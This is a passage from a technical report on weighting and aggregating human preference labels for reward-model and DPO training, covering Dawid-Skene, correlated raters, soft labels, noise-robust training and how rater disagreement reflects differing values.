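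Berend and Kontorovich show why this works. Suppose that, before any test, the developer's uncertainty about a rater's accuracy follows a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If the rater then gets $k$ of $m$ questions right, the best weight is

$$\hat w = \log\frac{\alpha+k}{\beta+m-k}.$$

Setting both parameters to 1 adds the one success and one failure, and means assuming that every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely. That assumption is too pessimistic for screened raters. The partial pooling described for topics uses the same formula, with 15 imagined successes and 5 imagined failures for a rater whose overall accuracy is 0.75.

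Without such a prior, no single rule is best for all possible accuracies. When raters have answered only a few questions, Berend and Kontorovich suggest weighting each rater by their score minus one half, which is never infinite. In their simulations with five experts, ordinary log-odds weights became the best choice after about 13 questions per expert in a test designed to make these cautious weights do badly. When they drew the experts' accuracies evenly from 0 to 1, log-odds weights needed about 60 questions to overtake the cautious weights, and the smoothed weights beat both at every sample size.

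Their guarantees require far more data. For five raters of accuracy 0.7, about 8,200 scored answers each would guarantee a 95% chance that every weight is within 0.2 of its true value. A normal approximation suggests about 800 would be enough in practice. That is still several times the 184 labels the average MultiPref rater gave. But a developer who only wants to choose the winners can usually tolerate larger errors in the weights.

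All these results assume somebody knows the answers to the test questions. Dawid-Skene scores raters against its own estimates of the answers, so the scores contain an additional error that the guarantees don't cover.

### A simulation that meets the assumptions

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) compared Dawid-Skene with a simpler rule from a working labelling system. Under this rule, every rater starts with a weight of 1. The weight rises by 0.1 whenever the rater agrees with the weighted vote and falls by 0.1 whenever they disagree, but stays between 0 and 2.

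The simulation had 1,500 items and 12 raters. Five raters were experts (accuracies of 0.85 to 0.97), five were mediocre (0.58 to 0.72), and two were less accurate still (0.35 to 0.50). The table shows the percentage of correct labels, averaged over 60 runs.

| Votes per item | Simple majority | Adjustable weights | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 88.2 |
| 5 | 87.3 | 88.1 | 94.4 |
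| 7 | 91.0 | 93.2 | 97.0 |

Dawid-Skene beat the majority vote by six to seven points. The adjustable weights made no difference with three votes per item, because any rater who agrees with the result more than half the time ends up at the upper limit. Experts and mediocre raters both ended with a typical weight of 2, whereas log-odds weights for accuracies of 0.91 and 0.65 differ by a factor of 3.7. With three votes, each rater's own vote is also a third of the result they are scored against, so even the two worst raters ended with a typical weight of 1.9.

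Much of the advantage came from those two raters. When Beskorovainyi replaced them with mediocre ones, Dawid-Skene's lead over the majority vote fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. The simulated raters erred independently, never skipped, and found all items equally difficult. Dawid-Skene assumes these conditions, so the results show what it can do at its best. Each rater also gave at least 375 labels on average, about twice as many as in MultiPref.

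On real data, learned weights can help only where labels conflict. *Snorkel* reports gains of 0.1 to 7.0 points over an unweighted vote on five tasks that averaged 1.2 to 2.3 labels per item. Those labels came mostly from hand-written rules, not people. Two tasks with the same average number of labels had gains of 0.1 and 2.8 points, so a developer can't predict the benefit from that average alone.

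### Copies can define the truth

*Snorkel* also gives an extreme example of errors that are not independent. Five of ten sources always vote the same way and are right half the time. The other five err independently and are right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten err independently estimates the accuracy of the first five at 100% and that of the other five at 50%.

The wrong explanation fits the votes better than the right one. Under either explanation, one group of five looks as if it were tossing coins. If the copies' vote is taken as the truth, the copies never make a mistake, whereas the five good sources occasionally disagree with each other, so they can't all be right every time. The votes are therefore about 1.3 times as probable per comparison under the wrong explanation. Over 100 comparisons, that ratio grows to about a trillion to one, so collecting more votes increases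 the model's confidence in the wrong explanation.

The effect also occurs with more accurate copies. In the earlier panel, three copies had an accuracy of 0.7 and a fourth, independent rater had an accuracy of 0.8. The best fit gives the copies an accuracy of 1 and the fourth rater 0.62, which is how often the fourth rater agrees with them. The combined labels are then the copies' votes. Similarly, raters 1 and 2 in the table of ten comparisons may agree because both are accurate or because one copied the other, and the votes would look identical in either case.

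Ueda and colleagues saw this difference when they added artificial workers to four real datasets. Workers who guessed independently barely lowered Dawid-Skene's accuracy, because it learned to give their answers little weight, but workers who all gave the same random answer lowered it on every dataset. In the experiment with nine AI judges, whose errors were strongly correlated, Dawid-Skene also gained little or nothing over a majority vote.

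*Snorkel* tries to find dependent pairs from the votes and adds them to the model. A pair counts only if its dependence is stronger than a threshold. If the threshold is too high, the model misses some copies. On one task, a very low threshold made the labels worse because the model began to fit coincidences. The system therefore sets the threshold automatically and lowers it only until the number of detected pairs is about to grow rapidly.

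### Adding skips to the model

The standard update uses only the votes that raters cast. A developer could instead treat a skip as a third answer and let the algorithm estimate how often each rater skips when A is better and when B is better. This would detect a rater who tends to skip when the longer response is better, as long as A always denotes the longer response. But it would not detect which comparisons are hard. The novices in the earlier example skip 10% of easy comparisons and 60% of hard ones, which averages 35% whether A or B is better, so the algorithm would give their skips no weight. When the expert chose A, two novices chose B and three skipped, it would still choose B, although A was better with probability 0.72.

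To use those skips, the model needs more hidden categories, such as an easy and a hard version of each correct answer. The algorithm can follow the same steps, but it has to estimate four numbers per rater instead of one, an accuracy and a skip rate at each of the two difficulty levels.

Before fitting such a model, a developer can check whether skips cluster. Any two novices in the example both skip 18.5% of comparisons, but would both skip 12% if their skips were unrelated. Clustering doesn't prove that difficulty is the cause, since two raters might avoid the same topic. Without clustering, the extra categories are unlikely to help.

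### Estimating difficulty and ability together

Examiners analyse tests with item response theory, which includes the Rasch model, the earlier model that subtracts difficulty from ability. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues point out in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) that examiners can fit the Rasch model directly because they know which answers are correct. GLAD, which multiplies ability by easiness, treats the correct answers as unknown and estimates them together with the abilities and difficulties. It alternates between updating the answers and adjusting the other two to fit them.

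In real votes, some items appear to be harder to judge than others. Han and colleagues found that Dawid-Skene predicts more items with evenly split votes than actually occur, both for dentists reading X-rays and for crowd workers judging sentences. Some models that include difficulty matched the actual pattern more closely, but Han and colleagues did not test whether these models also recover more correct answers.

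Estimating a comparison's difficulty from a few votes is hard. Three votes can only be unanimous or split 2 to 1, so the estimate depends heavily on which occurred and on the developer's prior assumptions. A comparison that fools all three raters will look easy. For a dataset the size of MultiPref, GLAD would have to estimate 10,461 difficulties from about 42,000 labels.

Singer and colleagues compared several methods on 16 real datasets in which each item has two possible answers. Their own method, CC-Rasch, gives each rater two abilities and each item two difficulties, one for each possible correct answer. The table shows the percentage of correct labels, calculated separately for each answer and then averaged.

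| Method | All 16 datasets | 11 datasets with at least ten labels per item | 2 datasets with fewer than five labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80.9 | 80.1 | 78.6 |
| Dawid-Skene | 84.4 | 85.1 | 78.5 |
| GLAD | 81.2 | 81.3 | 73.2 |
| CC-Rasch | 84.7 | 85.3 | 79.3 |

Preference datasets usually have three to five labels per comparison, so the last column is the most relevant. In that column, Dawid-Skene did no better than a majority vote and GLAD did five points worse. Two datasets are too few to settle the question, but the result is consistent with how hard it is to learn so much from so few votes. CC-Rasch's small advantage may not carry over to preference labels, because estimating a separate ability for each answer doesn't help when A and B are random positions.

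### Correcting for who labels what

Ueda and colleagues propose a correction that reduces the influence of people who label many items. They tested it on four crowdsourced datasets. In two of them, the correlation between the number of items a worker labelled and the worker's accuracy was about −0.38. In the other two, it was close to zero.

The correction helped mainly on the first two. The next table shows the percentage of correct labels on one of them, in which 164 workers judged whether one sentence implies another. The corrected figures are the best of three settings, so they are slightly too favourable.

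| Labels per item | Simple majority | Corrected majority | Dawid-Skene | Corrected Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9 | 80.9 | 75.7 | 79.8 |
| 5 | 84.5 | 87.1 | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| 8 | 89.6 | 90.8 | 92.5 | 92.7 |

With two labels per item, a majority vote must choose at random whenever the workers disagree. The correction instead chooses the label from the worker who labels fewer items, who is usually the more accurate of the two on this dataset. With five labels, Dawid-Skene can already identify the poor workers, so the correction adds almost nothing. On the datasets with little correlation, the correction usually made no difference or slightly lowered accuracy.

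Ueda and colleagues note that developers usually can't tell in advance whether the correction will help, because measuring the correlation requires correct answers.

### Questions with known answers

A developer can avoid much of this guesswork by hiding some comparisons with known answers among the rest. These show whether raters beat chance and also expose copies. If three people always agree but are right on only 70% of the test comparisons, their agreement doesn't make their answers correct.

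However, mixing a few known answers into Dawid-Skene doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the three copies judge 10,000 comparisons, 100 of them with known answers. They get 70 of those right, but the algorithm still counts them as right on nearly all the other 9,900, so it estimates their accuracy at 99.7%. The developer should estimate accuracy from the known answers alone and keep it fixed while combining the other votes. One of the methods Singer and colleagues compared works this way. On datasets where the possible answers were equally common, a weighted vote based on known answers recovered the rarest answer about as well as CC-Rasch, or better. Comparisons have this balance when the two responses appear in random order. Even with correct accuracies, log-odds weights would count the copies' vote three times.

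The main cost is the extra labelling. Measuring an accuracy of 0.75 with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 75 test comparisons. Testing all 227 people who labelled MultiPref would take about 17,000 additional judgments, increasing the number in the dataset by 41%. At the 1.30 dollars per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues report, these judgments would cost about 22,000 dollars. Twenty test comparisons per person would cost about a quarter as much, but the standard error would be about 10 points, so smoothing would matter more.

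Suitable test comparisons are harder to find for open-ended requests. The easiest to write are those with an obvious answer, such as when one response contains an arithmetic mistake. But a rater who notices arithmetic mistakes may be no better than others at judging an essay. If all the test comparisons were easy, the expert and the five novices from the earlier example would each score 95% and get equal weights. Their panel would be right 84.5% of the time, compared with 89.5% under the best rule and 87.5% if the developer followed the expert alone.

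A more representative test would draw comparisons at random from the dataset and pay several experts to judge them carefully. But MultiPref's two experts disagree on half of all comparisons. Keeping only the comparisons on which they agree would leave out the half where raters' accuracy is hardest to judge. If a third expert settled the disagreements, many of the "known" answers would rest on a two-to-one vote.

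## Do better weights produce better-trained models?

Better weights can improve a trained model, but the evidence from human labels is weak. In the most direct test, a model trained with a method that weights raters by their estimated reliability scored about three points higher on two AI-judged benchmarks. Some of that gain may be due to chance or to the comparisons the method discarded. On a fixed budget, labeling many comparisons once each usually produces a better model than labeling fewer comparisons several times each.

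### Three ways to train on the same vote

Suppose five raters of accuracy 0.7 err independently and vote 3 to 2 for A, so that A is better with probability 0.70. Let $d$ be the amount by which a reward model scores A above B. The developer can turn the vote into a training signal in three ways:

- A hard label records only that A won. The penalty is $-\log\sigma(d)$.
- A soft label records the probability $q$ that A is better, here 0.70. The penalty is $-q\log\sigma(d)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$.
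- A loss weight keeps the hard label but multiplies its penalty by a number that is smaller for doubtful comparisons, such as $2q-1$, here 0.4.

The same options exist for DPO, with $\beta\Delta$ in place of $d$. The table shows how strongly each one pushes the score difference upwards.

| Current score difference | 0 | 0.85 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Soft label of 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.25 |
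| Loss weight of 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

With the soft label, training stops raising A's score once the model gives A a probability of 0.70, and lowers the score if the probability goes higher. With the hard label, training keeps raising A's score, whether or not the loss is weighted. The weight only reduces this comparison's influence relative to others, so halving the weight of every comparison would leave the best reward model unchanged.

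For a hard label, the developer only needs the right winner, but soft labels and loss weights require a calibrated probability, meaning that A is better in 70% of the comparisons labelled 0.70. When the three raters from the earlier example, who share a leader, all choose A, log-odds weights give A a probability of 0.93 instead of 0.84. The hard label is the same either way, but the soft label would train the model towards a score difference of 2.54 instead of 1.65, and the loss weight would be 0.85 instead of 0.68.

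The developer also has to decide what the probability in a soft label refers to. If 60 of 100 raters choose A, the label could record that share, 0.60. But if there is a correct answer and each rater finds it independently with probability 0.6, the probability that A is better is above 0.999. Log-odds weights produce this higher number, but a Bradley-Terry reward model needs the 0.60.

### Errors shrink what the model learns

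Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, but a random 20% of labels record the opposite of what the person prefers. A then wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, and the learned score difference falls from 1.39 to 0.75. Strong preferences shrink the most:

| True share preferring A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the labels | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| True score difference | 0.41 | 1.39 | 2.94 | 4.60 |
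| Learned score difference | 0.24 | 0.75 | 1.21 | 1.35 |

An error rate of 20% is plausible. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, this is the expected rate if each choice independently has a 20% chance of differing from the person's settled preference.

If the error rate is the same everywhere, the model still ranks responses correctly, given enough data. Uneven errors can change the ranking. Suppose people value factual accuracy and a friendly tone equally, and would prefer a response with either advantage over one with neither 80% of the time. Raters misjudge accuracy in 35% of cases and tone in 5%. The model then learns a score of 0.36 for accuracy and 1.21 for tone. If one response is accurate but unfriendly and the other is friendly but inaccurate, the model predicts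 a 70% chance that people prefer the friendly one, although they would be evenly divided.

A developer who knows the error rate $\epsilon$ can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for robust DPO:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(\text{chosen}) - \epsilon\,\ell(\text{rejected})}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

Here $\ell(\text{chosen})$ is the ordinary DPO penalty, and $\ell(\text{rejected})$ is the penalty if the label were reversed. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, a label for A counts as 1.33 labels for A and −0.33 for B. Averaging over the 68% of labels for A and the 32% for B gives 0.80, the true preference. Conservative DPO instead gives every chosen response a soft label of 0.8, which shrinks the preference a second time, from 0.68 to 0.61.

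Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) tested these methods on a model with 1.5 billion parameters in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They reversed some of the labels on 19,852 comparisons, then used a separate reward model to compare each resulting model with a DPO model trained on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means the two were equally good.

| Labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
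|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Same soft label everywhere | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Correction for the known error rate | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The last two methods treat each comparison differently. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates during training whether a label is clean, reversed or tied. RW-DPO, from Luo and colleagues, gives a label less weight when the model strongly contradicts it.

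These methods probably get some of their benefit from training less strongly on every doubtful comparison, whether or not its label is wrong. Both beat ordinary DPO even when nobody had reversed any labels, with win rates of 53.8% and 52.8%. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than chance, while 26% to 51% of RW-DPO's corrections fell on reversed labels.

With one label per comparison, no method can find most individual errors. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, and a label has an even chance of having been reversed. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the 80% figure would be wrong at least 20% of the time about whether the label was reversed. Votes from other raters can supply the missing evidence.

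### Soft labels from models and from people

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, found a clear benefit from soft labels under nearly ideal conditions. They used a large reward model to assign a probability to each comparison, then trained smaller reward models on the exact probability, on versions rounded at random to five or three levels, and on hard labels drawn with that probability. On a separate benchmark, the smaller Llama model's accuracy was 81.9% with exact probabilities, 81.0% with five levels, 80.2% with three and 76.7% with hard labels. On new comparisons from the original dataset, the difference was only about half a point.

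Their theory requires the average label to equal the share of the population that prefers A, which the experiment guaranteed. To meet this requirement with human labels, they suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. Without such instructions, the scale may carry little information. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) checked the NVIDIA dataset by hiding one rater's judgment at a time. The hidden judgment agreed with the other raters only 3.65 percentage points more often when they had reported strong preferences than when they had reported weak ones.

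Soft labels from human votes have done less well. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models either on the majority winner or on every rater's label separately, which amounts to using the vote share as a soft label. On MultiPref, accuracy was 66.3% with majority labels and 64.8% with all labels. On HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, it was 68.3% and 67.8%. With 500 test comparisons from each dataset, these differences are too small to show that either approach is better. Training on all labels made the model less confident, but it was still almost as decisive where raters disagreed as where they agreed.

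*RA-DPO* (2026) also had mixed results on a task where several people judged whether text was sexist. With a Llama model, versions of DPO scored 0.596 to 0.600 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Ordinary fine-tuning with soft labels or weights for rater agreement scored 0.560 to 0.578. With a Qwen model, the approaches were statistically tied.

### RGPO and its three-point gain

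Huang and colleagues tested reliability weights on human preference labels. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), fits a Dawid-Skene model in which both the votes and the true answer can be A, B or a tie. RGPO then uses the most probable answer as a hard label, or discards the comparison if that answer is a tie.

RGPO then sets a loss weight. Each rater's reliability is the average of their estimated accuracies when the true answer is A, B and a tie. Among raters who chose a side, let $P$ be the share of total reliability belonging to those who chose A. The weight is

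$$\tfrac12\big[1+\tanh(1-H)\big], \qquad H = -P\log_2 P-(1-P)\log_2(1-P).$$

An even split gets a weight of 0.50 and a unanimous vote gets 0.88. A 3 to 1 vote among four equally reliable raters gets 0.59. These weights aren't calibrated probabilities. Two votes for A and two ties get the same weight as four votes for A, if RGPO keeps the comparison. A rater with a reliability of 0.9 counts only 1.5 times as much as one at 0.6, compared with 5.4 times under log-odds weights.

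The experiments used MultiPref and 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 requests, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder ones. In both, an AI judge compares each response with one from an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long responses.

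The table shows win rates for Llama with DPO on MultiPref.

| Labels and weights | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 35.55 | 43.7 |
| Equal votes, low-confidence labels removed | 36.08 | 45.2 |
| Equal votes, plus loss weights | 35.77 | 42.5 |
| Dawid-Skene labels, no loss weights | 37.48 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 38.30 | 46.6 |

Most of the gain came from the Dawid-Skene labels. Loss weights added about a point when used with those labels, but made the Arena-Hard result worse when used with equal votes.

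Across both datasets, both models and all three training methods, 32 of 36 results rose. The other four, all with Qwen, fell by 0.4 to 1.1 points. Huang and colleagues mark 15 of the gains as statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO. Some of the largest gains only reduced damage from training. SimPO on HelpSteer2 cut Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%, and adding RGPO raised it to 26.1%.

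The reported settings list a single random seed, so variation between training runs could be important. When Huang and colleagues tried flatter loss weights, changing the range from 0.50–0.69 to 0.50–0.66 raised the length-controlled win rate from 36.40% to 39.08%. Such a small change in the weights is unlikely to have caused a 2.7-point gain, which suggests that variation between runs is important, since RGPO's whole advantage over DPO was 2.75 points.

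Testing RGPO against confidence filtering doesn't settle whether RGPO gains by discarding doubtful comparisons, because the filter removed only individual labels, the 1,712 of 41,844 that raters had marked as unsure or guesses. RGPO discarded 1,753 more whole comparisons than the equal vote did. A fairer control would discard the 1,753 most evenly split comparisons and keep the majority winner on the rest.

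The results on HelpSteer2 are another reason for doubt, because that dataset doesn't identify its raters. Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as a rater, so everyone who gave the first label on a comparison counted as one person. They found consistent differences between the positions and argue that these carry useful information. But with DPO on Llama, the length-controlled win rate rose by 3.0 points, slightly more than on MultiPref, which does identify its raters. The gain may therefore not have come from knowing each person's reliability.

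The AI-judged benchmarks also don't show whether people would prefer the new models. When Zhang and colleagues ran the Arena-Hard judge on MultiPref, it picked a winner in 74% of comparisons where raters disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed. So a model could score well without learning which comparisons are close.

### What disappears with the ties

RGPO raised the share of comparisons classed as ties, and so discarded, from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. This left 7,424 MultiPref comparisons for training instead of 9,177. Huang and colleagues present the rise as evidence that RGPO detects ambiguity that a simple vote misses. But RGPO doesn't discard every even split. When raters split two to two over responses to a request for ways to keep food warm, it picked response A.

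Discarding or downweighting comparisons on which raters disagree is common practice, according to Ghafouri and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements in the same two datasets and found that errors in the AI responses accounted for only 14% of them in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Most involved unclear requests or matters of style, such as length and format. Removing these comparisons leaves the model with fewer examples of how raters choose in such cases.

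A model can learn from a tie that two responses deserve similar scores. Liu and colleagues varied the share of ties in a training set of fixed size, giving each tie a soft label of 0.5. Making a quarter of the comparisons ties barely changed the Llama model's accuracy on the separate benchmark (from 76.6% to 76.7%), but cut its average penalty against the larger model's probabilities from 1.04 to 0.33. Without ties, the small model mostly chose the right response but was far too confident. When every comparison was a tie, it learned nothing useful.

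Ties harm training when the developer labels one response the winner. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) added nearly equal pairs to DPO training for translation and summarization. Performance fell when they labelled the slightly higher-scoring response the winner, but it didn't fall in the same way when they changed the formula to give ties their own probability. A developer can therefore keep ties in the training data if the formula accounts for them.

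Whether close comparisons are worth keeping also depends on how noisy their labels are. With an error rate of 5%, one label gives 0.20 units of information about the score difference when the responses are equally good, and 0.07 when the true difference is 2. If raters err on 30% of the close comparisons, a label on equally good responses gives only 0.04. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that a model learned more from pairs with small predicted score differences. This may be because a synthetic judge supplied the labels, so close pairs didn't have the extra errors that people might make.

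Discarding comparisons after too many skips removes hard cases in the same way, but a skip doesn't mean the rater found the responses equally good. A soft label of 0.5 would be wrong if one response was clearly better and the raters lacked the knowledge to see it. Sending the comparison to someone who can judge it would allow the model to learn from it.

### More raters or more comparisons?

A reward model learns from many comparisons, so independent errors on different ones partly cancel out. Suppose a developer can buy 12,000 labels from raters who are each right 70% of the time. The developer could label 12,000 comparisons once each, or label 4,000 comparisons three times each and train on the majority choice, which is right 78.4% of the time.

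On close comparisons, the information in a label of accuracy $P$ is proportional to $(2P-1)^2$. If each rater's accuracy is 0.7, that is 0.16 for a single label and 0.32 for a majority of three, or 0.11 per label. Single labels therefore give about 1.5 times as much information for the same money. The ratio is 1.3 at an accuracy of 0.55 and 2.2 at 0.9. Keeping all three votes instead of only the winner would reduce this advantage.

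*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared these two options using 12,000 labels on four language tasks, none of them preference labelling. Single labels gave higher accuracy than repeated labels on every task with every model. Average accuracy for offensive language was 81.5% with single labels and 80.4% with repeated labels. For deciding whether one sentence implies another, it was 58.7% and 56.9%. A third option was to label 10,000 items once, then collect two more labels on the 1,000 items that were most surprising given a trained model's predictions. This scored 81.6% and 59.1% on the same two tasks, slightly better than single labels alone.

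Whether to collect one label per item or several can depend on the quality of the raters. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, prove that one label per item is better when rater quality exceeds a threshold and unlabelled items are plentiful. In *ActiveLab* (2023), the benefit of allowing repeat labels grew as raters became noisier.

Khetan and colleagues also show how to estimate raters' accuracy when no two raters judge the same item. They train a model on all the labels, compare each rater's labels with its predictions, and retrain with the resulting probabilities as soft labels. A careless rater disagrees with the model more often than a careful one. This could help with a dataset like PRISM, but if the model has learned the raters' shared mistakes, the method would overestimate the accuracy of raters who make them.

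More comparisons don't remove shared mistakes either. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, their effect on the ranking fades as the dataset grows, but if those wrong labels always favour the longer response, the model learns to prefer length, and learns it more precisely with more data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to a reward model's training data barely improved performance, while adding curated ones improved it steadily.

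Careful human judgment may therefore be most valuable on a small, well-chosen part of the data. *RLTHF* (2025) started from GPT-4o's preference labels, which were 74.7% accurate on one dataset, and selected comparisons for people to relabel. With human labels on 6% of the data, accuracy rose to 89.6%. The method treats the human labels as correct, so it doesn't protect against mistakes the people share.

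## What do the weights mean when raters want different things?

Weighting raters by accuracy makes sense only if their answers can be right or wrong by some standard. That standard can be a fact, the developer's judgment, or the majority view of some population. When raters disagree because they want different things from a response, weights based on agreement measure how typical each rater's preferences are, and raters with unusual preferences lose influence.

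### Doses, tone and moral questions

The derivation of the weights assumes that each comparison has a correct answer, which raters see imperfectly. Suppose two responses give different maximum doses of a medicine, and one dose is right. A rater who chooses the other response because of its dose has made a mistake, and a pharmacist's vote should count for more. But if both responses give the right dose, and one is brisk while the other is warm, a rater who prefers the brisk one hasn't made a mistake.

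A contested moral question, such as whether to lie to a dying relative, is harder to classify because philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers. Even if correct answers exist, nobody has an undisputed answer key, so a developer can't measure which raters are more accurate.

### Three roles for raters

Coyne argues that developers seldom make clear whether they want raters to extend the designers' judgment, provide evidence about something, or hold authority over how the system behaves.

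Raters who extend the designers' judgment should choose what the designers would have chosen. Coyne gives the example of InstructGPT, an early RLHF system whose developers at OpenAI wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. When they selected raters, agreeing with the researchers less than 75% of the time counted against an applicant. Log-odds weights fit this role well because the designers can judge a sample of comparisons themselves and use their own choices as the known answers.

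Log-odds weights suit raters who provide evidence about a fact, such as the correct dose. But some questions ask raters what a community thinks, such as whether it is offensive to repeat a slur from a popular song. For these questions, Coyne recommends recording the share of raters on each side, because the developer wants to know how opinion is divided.

The right weights then depend on what raters are asked. If they report their own reactions, nobody's reaction is more accurate than anyone else's, and weights should only make the sample match the population. For example, if a group makes up 20% of the population but 50% of the raters, its members should each get a weight of 0.4 and everyone else 1.6. If raters instead predict whether most people would be offended, their predictions can be right or wrong, and log-odds weights make sense again.

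Raters with authority resemble a small legislature. Their choices bind the developer because they represent the public, whether or not they are correct. Coyne would use this model to decide whether a system should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. There is a fact about who won, but the public deserves a say in whether the system should take a stance. Weighting these raters by accuracy would be inappropriate, much like giving extra votes to citizens who usually side with the majority.

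Coyne points out that it is self-defeating to recruit raters as representatives and then remove those who disagree. Giving dissenters weights near zero has the same effect but is harder to notice.

### A minority that looks inaccurate

Suppose 80% of raters belong to a majority and 20% to a minority. The two groups prefer the same response on half of all comparisons and opposite responses on the other half, which concern style. Every rater reports their own preference correctly 90% of the time.

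If many raters judge every comparison, an agreement-based method such as Dawid-Skene will treat the majority's preferences as the correct answers. Majority raters then have an estimated accuracy of 0.9 and a weight of 2.20. Minority raters match these answers 90% of the time on shared comparisons and 10% on style, so their estimated accuracy averages 0.5 and their weight is zero. If style made up 60% of comparisons, their weight would be negative.

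The minority loses its influence even on shared comparisons, where the groups agree about what makes a response good. Suppose one majority rater chooses A on a shared comparison and two minority raters choose B. The weights give A a 0.90 probability of being better. But all three raters are 90% accurate on such comparisons, so B is actually better with probability 0.90.

Separate weights for each topic would correct this mistake but do more harm on style. Minority raters would get a weight of 2.20 on shared comparisons and −2.20 on style, so each of their style votes for B would count as strong evidence for A.

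Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated a similar situation with 150 raters split 80/20 into two groups and five labels per item. As the groups disagreed on more items, Dawid-Skene and four other standard methods stayed accurate about the majority's views but increasingly missed the minority's. The paper's own model estimates a separate answer for each group. Its estimates of how careful each rater was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for MACE, a relative of Dawid-Skene. The simulated raters fit the new model's assumptions exactly, so its advantage would probably be smaller on real data.

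The problem also occurs with real raters. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three filters for careless raters on two datasets in which earlier checks had identified the careless ones. The filters often removed sincere raters who disagreed with the rest. Removing more than about 5% of raters moved the average label away from what sincere raters had said.

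Most careless raters in these datasets were hard to distinguish from sincere ones, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Agreement-based weights can reward that repetition. If the majority answers "no" to 70% of questions, a rater who always clicks "no" gets a weight of 0.85, while the minority raters in the example get zero. In preference labelling, showing the two responses in random order mostly prevents this, because a rater who always clicks A will match the majority only half the time.

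### Shared values and refusals

Shared preferences can also look like shared mistakes. When scored against the majority's answers, any two minority raters in the example are both marked wrong on 41% of comparisons, compared with 25% if their errors were independent. That is a correlation of 0.64, and by Kish's formula ten such raters count as about 1.5 independent ones.

If the ten raters all misread the style comparisons in the same way, a developer should reduce their combined weight. But if they want something different from a response than the other raters do, a developer who wants to know what the public prefers should count all ten. The votes are identical in both cases, so the developer can't tell from a model of the correlations whether to reduce the raters' weight.

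A rater may also skip because they find both responses unacceptable, whereas the earlier analysis treated a skip as a sign that the rater was unsure or the comparison was hard. For example, a rater who thinks the system should stay out of an election dispute may skip because both responses take a side. If four raters choose A, two choose B and four skip for this reason, A wins by two to one among those who answered, although six of the ten raters did not choose it. Those six votes train a reward model only to score A above B. Developers could record the difference by asking raters who skip whether they can't tell which response is better or find both unacceptable.

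### Answers without a settled preference

Raters may also have no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They looked for signs of this in PRISM, where some people had scored the same prompt and response more than once. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

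They classified 44 such cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of them and had constructed one on the spot in another 14. They selected these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the counts don't show how common the problem is.

The wording of a prompt affected ratings too. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also cite research showing that the order of options can change people's choices. They propose testing raters for this effect but did not measure it. All their results come from ratings of single items.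 Choices between two responses side by side may be more stable, especially when one is clearly better.

A rater with no preference is in effect guessing and should get a weight of zero. Reactions to wording are harder to handle, because a method that estimates accuracy from agreement will score raters as accurate if the same phrase sways them all.

Giving consistent raters more weight can also favor some views over others. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters judged prompts to be 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Weighting by consistency would therefore make the combined judgments stricter, and the data don't show whether stricter judgments are better.

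### Can "correct" mean what most people would choose?

For choices with no correct answer, Shapley and Grofman say "correct" can mean whatever an infinitely large population would choose by majority vote. If 60% of people prefer A, a randomly chosen rater is right with probability 0.6, and Condorcet's theorem still applies.

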